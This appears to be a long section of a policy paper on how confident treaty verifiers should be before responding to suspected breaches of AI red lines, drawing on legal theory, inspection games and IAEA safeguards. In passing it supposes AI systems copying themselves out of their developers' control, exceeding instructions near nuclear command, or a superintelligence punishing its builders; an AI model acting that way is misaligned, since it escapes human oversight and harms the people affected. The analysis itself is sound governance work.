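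Siegel and Strulovici also consider splitting acquittals into two verdicts. Scottish juries could long acquit with either "not guilty" or "not proven". Whether the distinction helps depends on how many of the people acquitted are guilty and how much harm suspicion does to the innocent. A verifier with a 90% threshold has good reason to want a similar distinction, because the lack of a finding is weak evidence that the accused party complied. In the hypothetical caseload, the secretariat would decline to make a finding in 160 cases, and 62 of those would be real breaches, so honest operators in the other cases would still be under suspicion.

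Suppose the secretariat cleared the 80 cases it rated at 10% and called the other 80 unresolved. About 10% of the cleared parties would be in breach, compared with about 68% of the unresolved ones. The 72 compliant parties it cleared would benefit, but the 26 compliant parties left unresolved would look worse than before.

The case for grading penalties also weakens if the accused party can settle. *Judicial Mechanism Design* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2021) models a defendant who knows whether he is guilty and can admit guilt in return for a known penalty. If he claims to be innocent, the best system imposes the harshest punishment allowed when the evidence passes a threshold, and no punishment otherwise. This makes a false claim of innocence as unattractive as possible.

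An AI treaty could similarly offer a moderate penalty to a state that admits an undeclared run. But in the model, every guilty defendant takes the deal, so everyone who goes to trial is innocent. The court must still be willing to punish some of them to keep the threat credible. Governments are unlikely to punish a nuclear-armed state they believe is innocent. The model also assumes that the accused knows whether it is guilty, but a government may not know what its own laboratories have done. A lighter penalty for admitting a breach seems sensible, but disputed cases would still need milder measures.

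### How heavier penalties affect the threshold

Under international law, a state may respond to another state's wrongful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break an obligation. Article 51 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) says they must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the act and the rights in question. It does not mention how sure the responding state is, so under this wording a government with 60% confidence in a grave breach would face the same limit as one with 99% confidence. The ladder would make the response depend on confidence as well as harm.

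Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that the first developer to build a well-behaved superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could gain so much that any treaty against racing would be unstable. He therefore proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should suffer a punishment more than proportionate to the advantage they gained. He wants the superintelligence itself to enforce this. He argues that if it shared human values, it would recognise treachery and could punish the people who built it or refuse to reward them. He claims only that the agreement would shift incentives somewhat, and accepts that it would not be enough to ensure safety.

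His proposal does not necessarily conflict with Article 51. He compares the response with the violator's gain, while Article 51 compares it with the victim's injury, and a penalty could be larger than the gain but still smaller than the injury.

The simplest argument for heavy penalties is that violators often escape them. Suppose a hidden run is worth 100 units to the state that carries it out, and there is a 50% chance of a finding against that state. The expected loss from a penalty of 100 would then be only 50, so the penalty has to exceed 200 to deter the run. This supports Manheim's view that a penalty equal to the gain is too small.

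But a heavier penalty also does more damage when it falls on an innocent party. Suppose states double the harm that sanctions in the ladder do to a compliant party, from 40 to 80, while the gain stays at 80. The confidence needed for sanctions rises from 60% to 70/(70 + 20), or about 78%. To keep it at 60%, the gain would have to rise from 80 to about 107, most likely through better deterrence.

If the secretariat responds to the heavier penalty by demanding more proof, fewer violators will face it. If the chance of a finding fell from 50% to 25%, the penalty needed to deter the run would rise from 200 to 400, which would be a reason to demand still more proof. Siegel and Strulovici recall the economist Gary Becker's result that extreme penalties are best when the main aim is to save on law enforcement, but it assumes that only guilty people risk arrest. A secretariat relying on power readings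 could not meet that condition, though Manheim's superintelligence might come close if it really could tell who had cheated.

People who decide cases do not always demand more proof when the penalty is heavier. Siegel and Strulovici cite research on violent crimes short of homicide in North Carolina, which found that defendants who went to trial were more likely to be convicted when they faced longer sentences. This is weak evidence about treaties, because jurors often don't know what sentence will follow. Diplomats who vote on a finding would know which sanctions it triggers, and might well reject good evidence to avoid them. A treaty could reduce this risk by having one panel decide the facts and another body choose the response. Siegel and Strulovici favour a similar separation in trials, so that new sentencing options don't change the decision about guilt.

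### Problems with climbing step by step

A state could exploit the ladder by keeping every incident too minor to justify much of a response. Suppose six anomalies at one site are each twice as likely if there is a hidden run as if there isn't. From a 2% prior, any one of them raises confidence to only about 4%, enough for a letter, so a secretariat that judged them separately would send six letters. But if the anomalies are independent, together they raise confidence to about 57%, enough for a pause.

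Adding up the evidence is a better answer to this tactic than imposing a partial penalty for each anomaly, which would also punish careless but compliant operators. The secretariat would have to count reassuring evidence too, and allow for the many anomalies that a country with hundreds of data centres will produce by chance.

Delay is a more serious problem when a run is nearly finished. Baker and colleagues expect that requests for clarification and political deliberations could take days, and a developer can copy a finished model quickly. However, the formula doesn't require the secretariat to try every rung in turn. At 36% confidence, the secretariat can demand a pause immediately and ask its questions afterwards. Governments may still take the rungs in order, and the accused party may use each one to delay. A treaty could prevent some of this by setting deadlines for answers and allowing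 an emergency pause before any inspection.

People may also treat a pause as a verdict. News reports have mistaken an early ICJ order for a ruling on genocide, and a US official publicly accused Anthropic of recklessness after the Fable 5 shutdown. If suspicion raised the harm of a pause to a compliant party from 10 to 25, the confidence needed to order one would rise from 18% to about 38%. The secretariat could then no longer justify a pause at the data centre on the alarm and the missing chips alone.

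Pauses would carry less stigma if they were a normal part of regulation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development whenever the risks were unacceptable, even if the developer had followed every rule. Some pauses would therefore have nothing to do with cheating. That would help with declared runs, but it is hard to order a pause of a suspected secret run without implying that somebody may have lied.

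Finally, a verifier may escalate out of habit. Once inspectors have visited a site and officials have spent months on the case, a pause can seem like the natural next step even if confidence has not changed. Even the mildest response can spread suspicion if the verifier uses it carelessly. At a 2% prior, every data centre just meets the 2% threshold for a request for clarification. Sending them all the same questions would be harmless, much like ordinary reporting, but treating each answer as a reason to investigate further would do harm. SIPRI records Krass's warning that too much emphasis on guaranteeing detection would overload a system with "ambiguities and suspicions" and damage the confidence it was meant to build.

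An intermediate verdict can also weaken a verifier's incentive to keep investigating. In Siegel and Strulovici's 2019 model, adding such a verdict makes further evidence more valuable in some cases but less valuable when confidence is just above the level the verdict requires. A secretariat that had ordered a pause at 20% confidence might feel little pressure to settle the matter, while a compliant operator lost money every week. It would help if each pause ended after, say, 30 days unless the secretariat could show that its confidence was still above the threshold. The secretariat would then have to keep investigating or let the operator restart. A state hiding a run could try to wait out the 30 days, so the treaty would also need to extend the pause whenever the accused party blocked the investigation.

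## Setting different thresholds for different red lines

Under a single 90% threshold for findings, declaring that a chatbot had posed as a person would require as much confidence as declaring that an AI system had copied itself out of its developer's control. States could instead set a separate threshold for each red line when they write the treaty. A government doesn't know then whether it will be the accuser or the accused, so it has some reason to choose fairly.

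Negotiators could sort the red lines by four properties. Severity is how much harm a breach would do if nobody responded. Reversibility is whether anyone could repair that harm later. A government can switch off a surveillance system, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The time left to act determines how much of the harm a finding could still prevent. The harm from a false finding depends largely on who is accused, since a nuclear power could respond in ways far more damaging than a company's lawsuit.

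In the threshold formula, F/(F + M), F is the harm of a false finding and M is the harm of a missed breach. Severity, reversibility and time all affect M, so a red line against a severe breach doesn't automatically get a low threshold. If a finding would come too late to prevent anything, M is small even for a severe breach, which raises the threshold.

### When waiting has value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner can build on a natural area now or leave it alone, without knowing how much people will value it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this uncertainty is a reason to convert land more slowly when the change is irreversible. The owner can wait and still build next year, but can't build now and restore the wilderness if it turns out to be precious. Claude Henry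 published a related result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. The value of waiting comes from the chance to learn, so the effect doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

A breach finding is partly irreversible too, because the secretariat can retract it but can't undo any bankruptcies or fighting that followed. In the earlier example, the option of an inspection raised the threshold for an immediate finding from 10% to 50% because it offered a chance to learn more first.

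Waiting can also do irreversible harm if the breach is real and continues. Suppose conclusive evidence is on its way, and p is the probability that the breach is real. If A is the lasting harm that acting immediately would do to an innocent party, and D is the lasting harm that a real breach would do during the delay, then the expected harm is A × (1 − p) from acting immediately and D × p from waiting. Acting immediately therefore does less expected harm when p is above A/(A + D).

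| | Delay does 1 unit of lasting harm | Delay does 9 units of lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Action does 1 unit of lasting harm | 50% | 10% |
| Action does 9 units of lasting harm | 90% | 50% |

The threshold should be near 10% for briefly shutting down a system that may be copying itself, and near 90% for making a public accusation about a surveillance programme that has run for years. When acting and delaying would both do permanent damage, irreversibility alone doesn't favour either.

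Expecting better evidence later does not always give states a reason to be stricter now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model people who consume something that may cause damage in future, while scientists gradually learn how much. The prospect of learning leads to earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" (how much an uncertain future makes them hold back today) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble). In a common model that describes attitudes to risk with a single number, this condition holds only when that number is below 1, and economists often use higher values. People who expect to learn soon may take more risk now because they plan to adjust later. The secretariat could reason the same way about an inspection due next month, if it could still repair any harm done before then.

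### Five red lines compared

The table applies the four properties to five red lines. The error cost ratios (M/F) are invented, and the thresholds follow from them, so the figures illustrate the method and are not recommendations.

| Red line | Severity | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time left to act | Cost of a false finding | M/F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with nuclear command | Extreme | No | Minutes | Extreme | 1/9 | 90% |
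| Self-replication | High, perhaps extreme | Not once copies spread | Hours or days | Moderate | 4 | 20% |
| Weapons assistance | Extreme | No | Weeks or months | Fairly high | 3 | 25% |
| Mass surveillance | High | Partly | Months or years | High | 1/3 | 75% |
| Impersonation | Usually low | Mostly | Weeks | Low | 1 | 50% |

Interference with nuclear command has the highest threshold even though it is the most dangerous breach. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that experts warn such an incident could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The AI might instead have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control. Declaring a breach in those minutes would do little to stop the interference and could start the war that the red line is meant to prevent.

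Less drastic steps would need much less confidence. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline that governments could use to tell each other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Even a 1% suspicion would justify a call. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University warns that a considered Chinese response can take days. An unanswered call would be weak evidence of an attack if the other side's officials usually need days to reply.

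The IDAIS red line on self-replication would forbid any system from copying itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Copies could soon reach computers that nobody can find, so delay may do permanent harm. The accused party would usually be a developer whose system had misbehaved, and a false finding might lead to a shutdown and an investigation. This case for a low threshold fails if the finding is that a government released the system on purpose. That accusation would need its own, higher threshold, even though it concerns the same event. Researchers already dispute a claim that existing systems have replicated themselves, so a 20% threshold could matter soon.

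Weapons assistance can also cause permanent harm, because nobody can bring back the dead or recall published instructions. But an attacker still has to obtain materials and make the weapon, which gives investigators some time. Withdrawing a widely used model would also harm many innocent customers. These differences are modest, so the threshold for weapons assistance is only slightly higher than the one for self-replication.

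The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists social scoring and mass surveillance as another possible prohibition. Surveillance usually does its harm over years, so investigators have time to gather documents and testimony, and a government falsely accused of persecuting its citizens may expel the investigators. Both are reasons to require more proof. But someone imprisoned for ten years because of an AI system's report can't get those years back. A negotiator who gave this harm more weight might set M equal to F, which would lower the threshold from 75% to 50%.

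Another of the campaign's examples is a ban on systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human. Most cases do limited damage, and a company can correct the system or appeal a fine, so wrongly declaring a breach is about as bad as missing one. The exact threshold also matters less here because the evidence is easy to get. Testers can hold a few hundred conversations with the system and see whether it claims to be human.

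### Tiers that already exist

Regulators and companies already sort AI risks into tiers, but the tiers mostly determine consequences. Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses a prohibited practice, such as social scoring, faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to tell people they are talking to an AI system is €15 million or 3%. Authorities must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when they set a fine, but the Act doesn't require them to be more or less certain that a graver infringement happened.

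OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two main levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. The framework doesn't require a different degree of confidence for each level, although the company has treated a model as High without definitive evidence.

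The framework also shows how a definition can determine when proof becomes available. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Progress over several months is easier to measure than superhuman ability, but by the time anyone has measured it, much of the time to act has passed.

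### Moving the line instead of the proof

States can also keep a high standard of proof and move the red line earlier, by banning something that is easier to prove and happens well before the danger begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop anyone from building superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction.

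Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, so the draft limits computation instead. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, apart from authorised exceptions, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none. The ban is deliberately strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computation.

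The draft applies the same idea to hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility, and each country must keep an accurate register of such clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of computation. At the suspicious data centre, the secretariat could find a breach by showing that the register was wrong, without having to prove what the missing chips had computed.

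An invented example shows how much a safety margin can help. Suppose that danger begins at 10²⁵ operations and that the verifier's estimates of a run's size are typically off by a factor of two (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale). To protect innocent parties, the verifier declares a breach only when its estimate is at least three times the limit. A run exactly at the limit would then trigger a false finding about 6% of the time.

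| Limit | Level at which danger begins | Chance of a finding against a run at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 6% |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 96% |
| 10²⁴, one year later | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 56% |
| 10²⁴, two years later | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 8% |

Lowering the limit tenfold raises the chance of catching a run at the danger level from 6% to 96%, with the same instruments and the same standard of proof. But the treaty then forbids every run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, although none of them is dangerous in this example.

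The last two rows show how the margin shrinks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A single advance can also cut it sharply. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms and lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the change needs American and Chinese approval. Without such measures, a verifier's findings about a limit could remain accurate after the limit had stopped keeping people safe.

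Finke (2026) finds a similar problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* when he considers how states should decide to relax a compute limit. Conditions that are easy to verify generally capture the real risk less accurately. The 10²⁴ limit is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it measures the size of a run, and danger also depends on the data and algorithms.

A buffered limit should make a finding less damaging to the accused, because exceeding a limit is a milder charge than trying to build a catastrophic weapon. MIRI's draft treaty largely loses this advantage by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The accuser therefore avoids the problem Bosnia faced at the ICJ, where it had to prove what Serbian leaders knew. But a laboratory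 that miscounted its operations would be accused of the most serious act in the treaty. A government that wanted both easy proof and a mild charge could keep the limit and drop the presumption.

The draft's rules on suspected violations set deadlines but no required level of confidence. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. "Credible information" is enough to justify inspecting a site that another party suspects (a "challenge inspection") if the United States and China both agree to the inspection. The inspected country must grant access within 24 hours. "Credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the treaty's council reviews them afterwards.

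These phrases don't require more proof for a strike than for an inspection. In one respect a strike needs less agreement, because a state may strike without the council's prior approval but can't send inspectors without it. The authors expect governments to act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and they are probably right. The standard for a strike should still be clearer, because a government deciding whether to join or condemn one would want to know how sure the attacker had to be.

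The draft deals better with chips that inspectors can't check. If the technical body can't be sure enough how the chips are being used, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. For the locked hall at the data centre, this would work much like a pause. Nobody would have to declare a breach, and the operator could restart the chips once inspectors had a way to verify its work without seeing military secrets.

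### Vague lines and disputed tiers

Some of the most serious red lines are among the hardest to define. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Some of the experts noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary. Others doubted that anyone could verify human control of weapons, because a person who approves every recommendation without thinking looks much like one who reviews each carefully. Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

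Low thresholds make vague wording more dangerous. Suppose the secretariat is 90% sure that a system copied itself, but 70% sure that the developer's general permission to "manage its own servers" counts as explicit approval. Its confidence in a breach is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. That exceeds the 20% threshold, so it would declare a breach even though it thinks the copying was probably approved. A treaty could avoid this by applying the threshold only to the facts and having a separate body rule on what the words mean. Even an arbitrary definition would be better than an unclear one, because developers can comply with an arbitrary rule if they know what it prohibits.

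Governments will also disagree about the tiers. A state that watches its citizens closely will want a high threshold for surveillance, and a state with many large data centres will want one for undeclared runs. Finke points out that what governments want from an agreement may depend heavily on how far ahead the leading country is. If that gap changed, a government might try to reopen thresholds it had accepted a year earlier.

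One incident can fall under several red lines with different thresholds. For example, an AI agent might be suspected of copying itself onto a hospital's computers and posing as a doctor. If the secretariat is 30% sure of the copying and 45% sure of the impersonation, the thresholds in the table would let it declare a breach for the copying but not for the impersonation, even though it has better evidence of the impersonation. Expected-cost reasoning can justify this because missing a spreading system is much worse than missing an impersonation, but the secretariat would struggle to explain the result to the developer or the public.

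A low threshold also changes which cases people bring. Suppose accusers normally refer 10 cases of self-replication a year, each with a 60% chance of being a breach. Once they learn that a 20% chance is enough for a finding, they add 40 weaker cases at 25%. The secretariat would go from 10 findings, 4 of them false, to 50, 34 of them false, with the threshold at 20% throughout. Negotiators who estimated the number of false findings from past cases would badly underestimate it.

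One remedy is to limit the number of inspections that accusations can trigger. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which gives accusers a reason to save them for stronger cases. The limit also gives a country with something to hide a reason to welcome inspections of harmless sites, because they use up the quota.

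## How reliably breaches can be detected and how inspected parties react

The secretariat's power alarm, which catches 45% of hidden runs and goes off at 5% of compliant sites, is an invented example, and nobody seems to have measured such rates for AI. Nuclear inspectors have had numerical targets for detection and false alarms since the 1970s. Their record shows how far a verifier can fall short even with good instruments and regular access. How inspected parties react also matters, because a state has less reason to obey the rules if it expects to be accused even when it does.

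### Detection targets for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian plants to bombs. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that in 1977 an advisory group set figures for how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should notice, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The group offered these figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

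The amount that matters, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's glossary (2022) puts it at 8 kg for plutonium. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, have argued for about one-eighth of that, which would make the inspectors' job much harder.

How soon inspectors should notice diverted nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary set detection goals of one month for separated plutonium and three months for spent fuel. Cochran finds it puzzling that the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need. He also thinks even a month would give diplomats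 too little time to stop the state from building a bomb.

The 2001 glossary lists two detection levels, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), with a false-alarm rate usually set at 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a middle level of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate. The detection levels determine how many items inspectors check. The IAEA's formula is

items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

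where N is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing a theft, and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that a thief needs four of them to get 8 kg. Inspectors must check 438 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one, but only 55 for a 20% chance. The real chance of detection can be lower, because an instrument may fail to recognise a container that someone has tampered with.

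The IAEA keeps its false-alarm rate to 5%, mainly to limit the number of discrepancies that its staff have to investigate. The rate isn't a standard for how sure governments should be before they accuse a state of cheating. The agency defines non-compliance as a violation of a state's safeguards agreement, and that definition doesn't specify a level of certainty either.

### Losing 8 kg in 8,000

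Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles it as liquids and powders. The operator has to measure the plutonium and balance the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a site with only countable items, the nuclear material on hand should match the records exactly. At a reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects a gap between the two because every measurement is slightly wrong. A state can exploit this by taking some plutonium, recording everything else honestly and letting the loss pass as measurement error.

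For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1%. The typical error (one standard deviation) is therefore 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". If the errors follow a bell curve and the verifier accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm should go off when measurements show more than 132 kg missing. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure, before the alarm would detect the theft 95% of the time. If the thief took 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody took anything.

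| False-alarm rate | Amount missing that sets off the alarm | Chance of catching an 8 kg loss | Loss that the alarm catches 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 186 kg | 1.3% | 318 kg |
| 5% | 132 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 30% | 42 kg | 34% | 174 kg |

Making the alarm more sensitive barely helps. Even with a 30% false-alarm rate, it catches only a third of small thefts. To catch an 8 kg loss 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator would have to measure its plutonium about 33 times more precisely.

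Checking the material balance every month would help if a state took all 8 kg at once. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg, and the test would detect the theft about a third of the time. But if errors in different months are unrelated, twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm at a plant where nothing was taken. If the state instead took two-thirds of a kilogram each month, the chance of an alarm during the year would be only 53%.

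According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that technical and political obstacles prevented the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants. Cochran estimated in 2005 that a state with a large reprocessing plant could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

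Inspectors have done better at uranium plants by also wiping surfaces with cloth and analysing the dust. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, thought this had dramatically improved confidence in the IAEA's ability to catch a plant secretly making highly enriched uranium, because such plants can hardly avoid releasing particles and the analysis is very precise. A plant that makes only reactor fuel should not contain highly enriched particles, so finding one is much stronger evidence than a discrepancy in the material accounts. An inspector could still have carried the particle in on their clothing, so sampling teams can swipe their own hands and clothes before they enter to check for contamination.

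### Deciding whether to cheat

Under a treaty, the inspected party can study the inspectors' methods before deciding whether to commit a breach, whereas in most statistical tests the thing being tested doesn't react to the test. Mathematicians call models of the conflict between inspector and inspected party inspection games. Avenhaus (2004) writes in *Applications of Inspection Games* that the inspector wants above all to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as quickly and reliably as possible.

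*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control problems of the 1960s. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version in 1962. Suppose a state can cheat once, in either of two months, and the verifier can make only one inspection, which catches only cheating in the same month. The state can see whether the inspectors have come. If they always come in the same month, the state will cheat in the other. When the state would gain as much from a successful violation as it would lose by getting caught, the verifier's best plan is to come in the first month with probability one-third. Neither month is then a better time to cheat, but the state can still expect to gain by cheating.

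The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness, because a country that has just had its twentieth can cheat for the rest of the year without risking another. The verifier should keep the timing of inspections unpredictable and be willing to end a year with some unused.

Dresher's inspectors never accuse an innocent state. To see what false alarms do, suppose that undetected cheating is worth 10 units to a state and that a finding costs it 20, whether or not it is guilty. For now, assume that the verifier makes a finding after every alarm. If D is the detection probability and A is the false-alarm rate, a state that cheats can expect 10 × (1 − D) − 20 × D. A state that complies can expect −20 × A, because it will sometimes suffer a false finding. Cheating does not pay if

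D ≥ (10 + 20A)/30

With no false alarms, the verifier needs to catch a third of violations to deter cheating. This rises to 37% with a 5% false-alarm rate and 53% with a 30% rate. False alarms weaken the reason to comply because a party that complies may be punished anyway. Lowering the alarm's threshold increases both detection and false alarms, so in this example it strengthens deterrence only if it adds more than two percentage points of detection for every three of false alarms.

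The plutonium alarm detects theft far less often than deterrence requires. In one case it catches an 8 kg theft 6% of the time, when deterrence requires 37%. In another it catches the theft 34% of the time, when deterrence requires 53%. A heavier penalty could in theory compensate for the low detection rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a penalty of about 840 units would deter a theft worth 10. But an honest state would then expect to lose 42 units a year to false findings, more than four times what a thief could gain, and would have good reason to leave the treaty.

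A better option is to investigate alarms before penalizing anyone. Suppose a sensitive alarm catches 60% of breaches and goes off at 30% of compliant sites. If an investigation then confirms 90% of the real breaches and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, 54% of violators will be found in breach, but only 3% of compliant parties will be. Deterrence now requires finding only 35% of violators in breach, well below that 54%. The verifier can tolerate many false alarms as long as investigations do little harm to innocent parties.

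All these figures depend on how much the inspected party values cheating, which the verifier will not know. A government that thinks a hidden run could decide its rivalry with another power may value it at 100 units instead of 10. The verifier would then have to catch 84% of violations, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%.

### Chilling harmless work

False findings also affect people who never intended to cheat. The threshold formula compares the harm of a false finding with the harm of a missed breach once a case has arisen. *Burden of Proof*, by the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow, considers how the standard of proof changes what people do beforehand. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that might look like violations. Kaplow argues that the best standard balances these effects and depends on factors that have almost nothing to do with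 the reasoning behind the balance of probabilities.

In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow (2011) finds that the results change strikingly when the model includes harmless conduct. In earlier models, people decided only whether to do something harmful, so lowering the standard of proof could not discourage harmless conduct.

An operator might, for example, want to devote a whole data centre to a climate simulation for two months, knowing that the power readings would resemble those of a hidden run. Suppose operators are considering 100 such projects, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, and that a false finding would lose the operator 20 units. If each project has a 5% chance of leading to a false finding, the expected loss per project is 1 unit. Operators will drop the roughly 10 projects worth less than that, which together are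 worth about 5 units. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 6 units, and operators will drop about 60 projects worth about 180 units in total. A count of false findings would not include the value of these dropped projects, because a project that never starts cannot lead to a false finding.

If the higher rate came with a lower standard of proof that prevented two extra hidden runs, each run would have to do about 88 units of harm just to justify the lost projects. A run that might help someone cause a pandemic could easily do that much harm, but one that would produce an ordinary model probably would not.

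Kaplow's argument can therefore support a standard of proof above or below 50%. Few useful activities look like an AI system copying itself onto a stranger's computer, so a low standard for that breach would discourage little useful work. A low standard for hidden runs might discourage a great deal, because much of the AI industry routinely does heavy computing for weeks. In practice, nobody can easily count the projects that operators abandoned out of fear.

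Lowering the standard of proof is only one way to increase deterrence. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) analyses the standard together with enforcement effort and the size of the penalty. A treaty could keep a demanding standard and pay for more inspectors, which would catch more violators while exposing fewer compliant operators to mistaken penalties than a lower standard would.

### What one alarm proves

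Suppose the secretariat replaced its power alarm with a much better one that caught 90% of hidden runs and still went off at 5% of compliant sites. With the same 2% prior (20 hidden runs among 1,000 sites), 18 of its 67 alarms would come from real breaches. The probability that an alarm indicated a real breach would be about 27%, compared with 16% for the old alarm.

Catching the remaining 10% of hidden runs would raise confidence only to 29%, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. When breaches are rare, most alarms come from compliant sites, so a verifier that wants to make sound accusations should usually work on false alarms first. When the new alarm does not go off, the probability of a breach falls from 2% to about 0.2%, which makes the absence of an alarm more informative than it was with the old one.

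A second alarm of the same quality would raise confidence from 27% to 87% if the two tests' errors were unrelated. Repeating the same test would probably raise it much less. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which average out over many measurements, from systematic errors, which stay the same when the measurement is repeated. For example, a site that set off the power alarm because of unusual commercial work would set it off again the following week.

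The prior also depends on how well the treaty deters cheating. If better enforcement cut the share of sites hiding a run from 2% to 0.5%, confidence after an alarm would fall from 27% to about 8%. About 11 in 12 alarms would then be false, and governments might conclude that the system was failing even though it had prevented three-quarters of the breaches. The secretariat should therefore not judge its alarm only by the share of alarms that are false.

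### Error rates for AI evidence

There appear to be no measured error rates for detecting a training run that a state is trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verifiers to have difficulty working out what chips are doing from outside measurements, such as power use, when a well-resourced government wants to mislead them. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because verifiers could record the measurements that known kinds of work produce. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they review need years of research, although physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology.

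Baker and colleagues think states could probably circumvent monitoring devices built into or attached to chips until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

Compute accounting, a proposed method, resembles the plutonium balance. An operator records how its chips' time was used, and the verifier checks the records, perhaps by rerunning some of the work. The aim is to show that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a banned run. A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that a banned run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 280,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the accounts were accurate to 1%, a figure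 chosen for illustration, the typical error would be more than 30 times the size of the run. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the run only slightly more than 5% of the time.

Counting the chips themselves is easier, because they are separate items, like fuel rods, and the gap between the expected and actual count should be zero. The missing chips at the suspicious data centre might therefore justify a higher likelihood ratio than the 3 in the earlier example, unless operators often lose track of hardware that has failed or been sent for repair.

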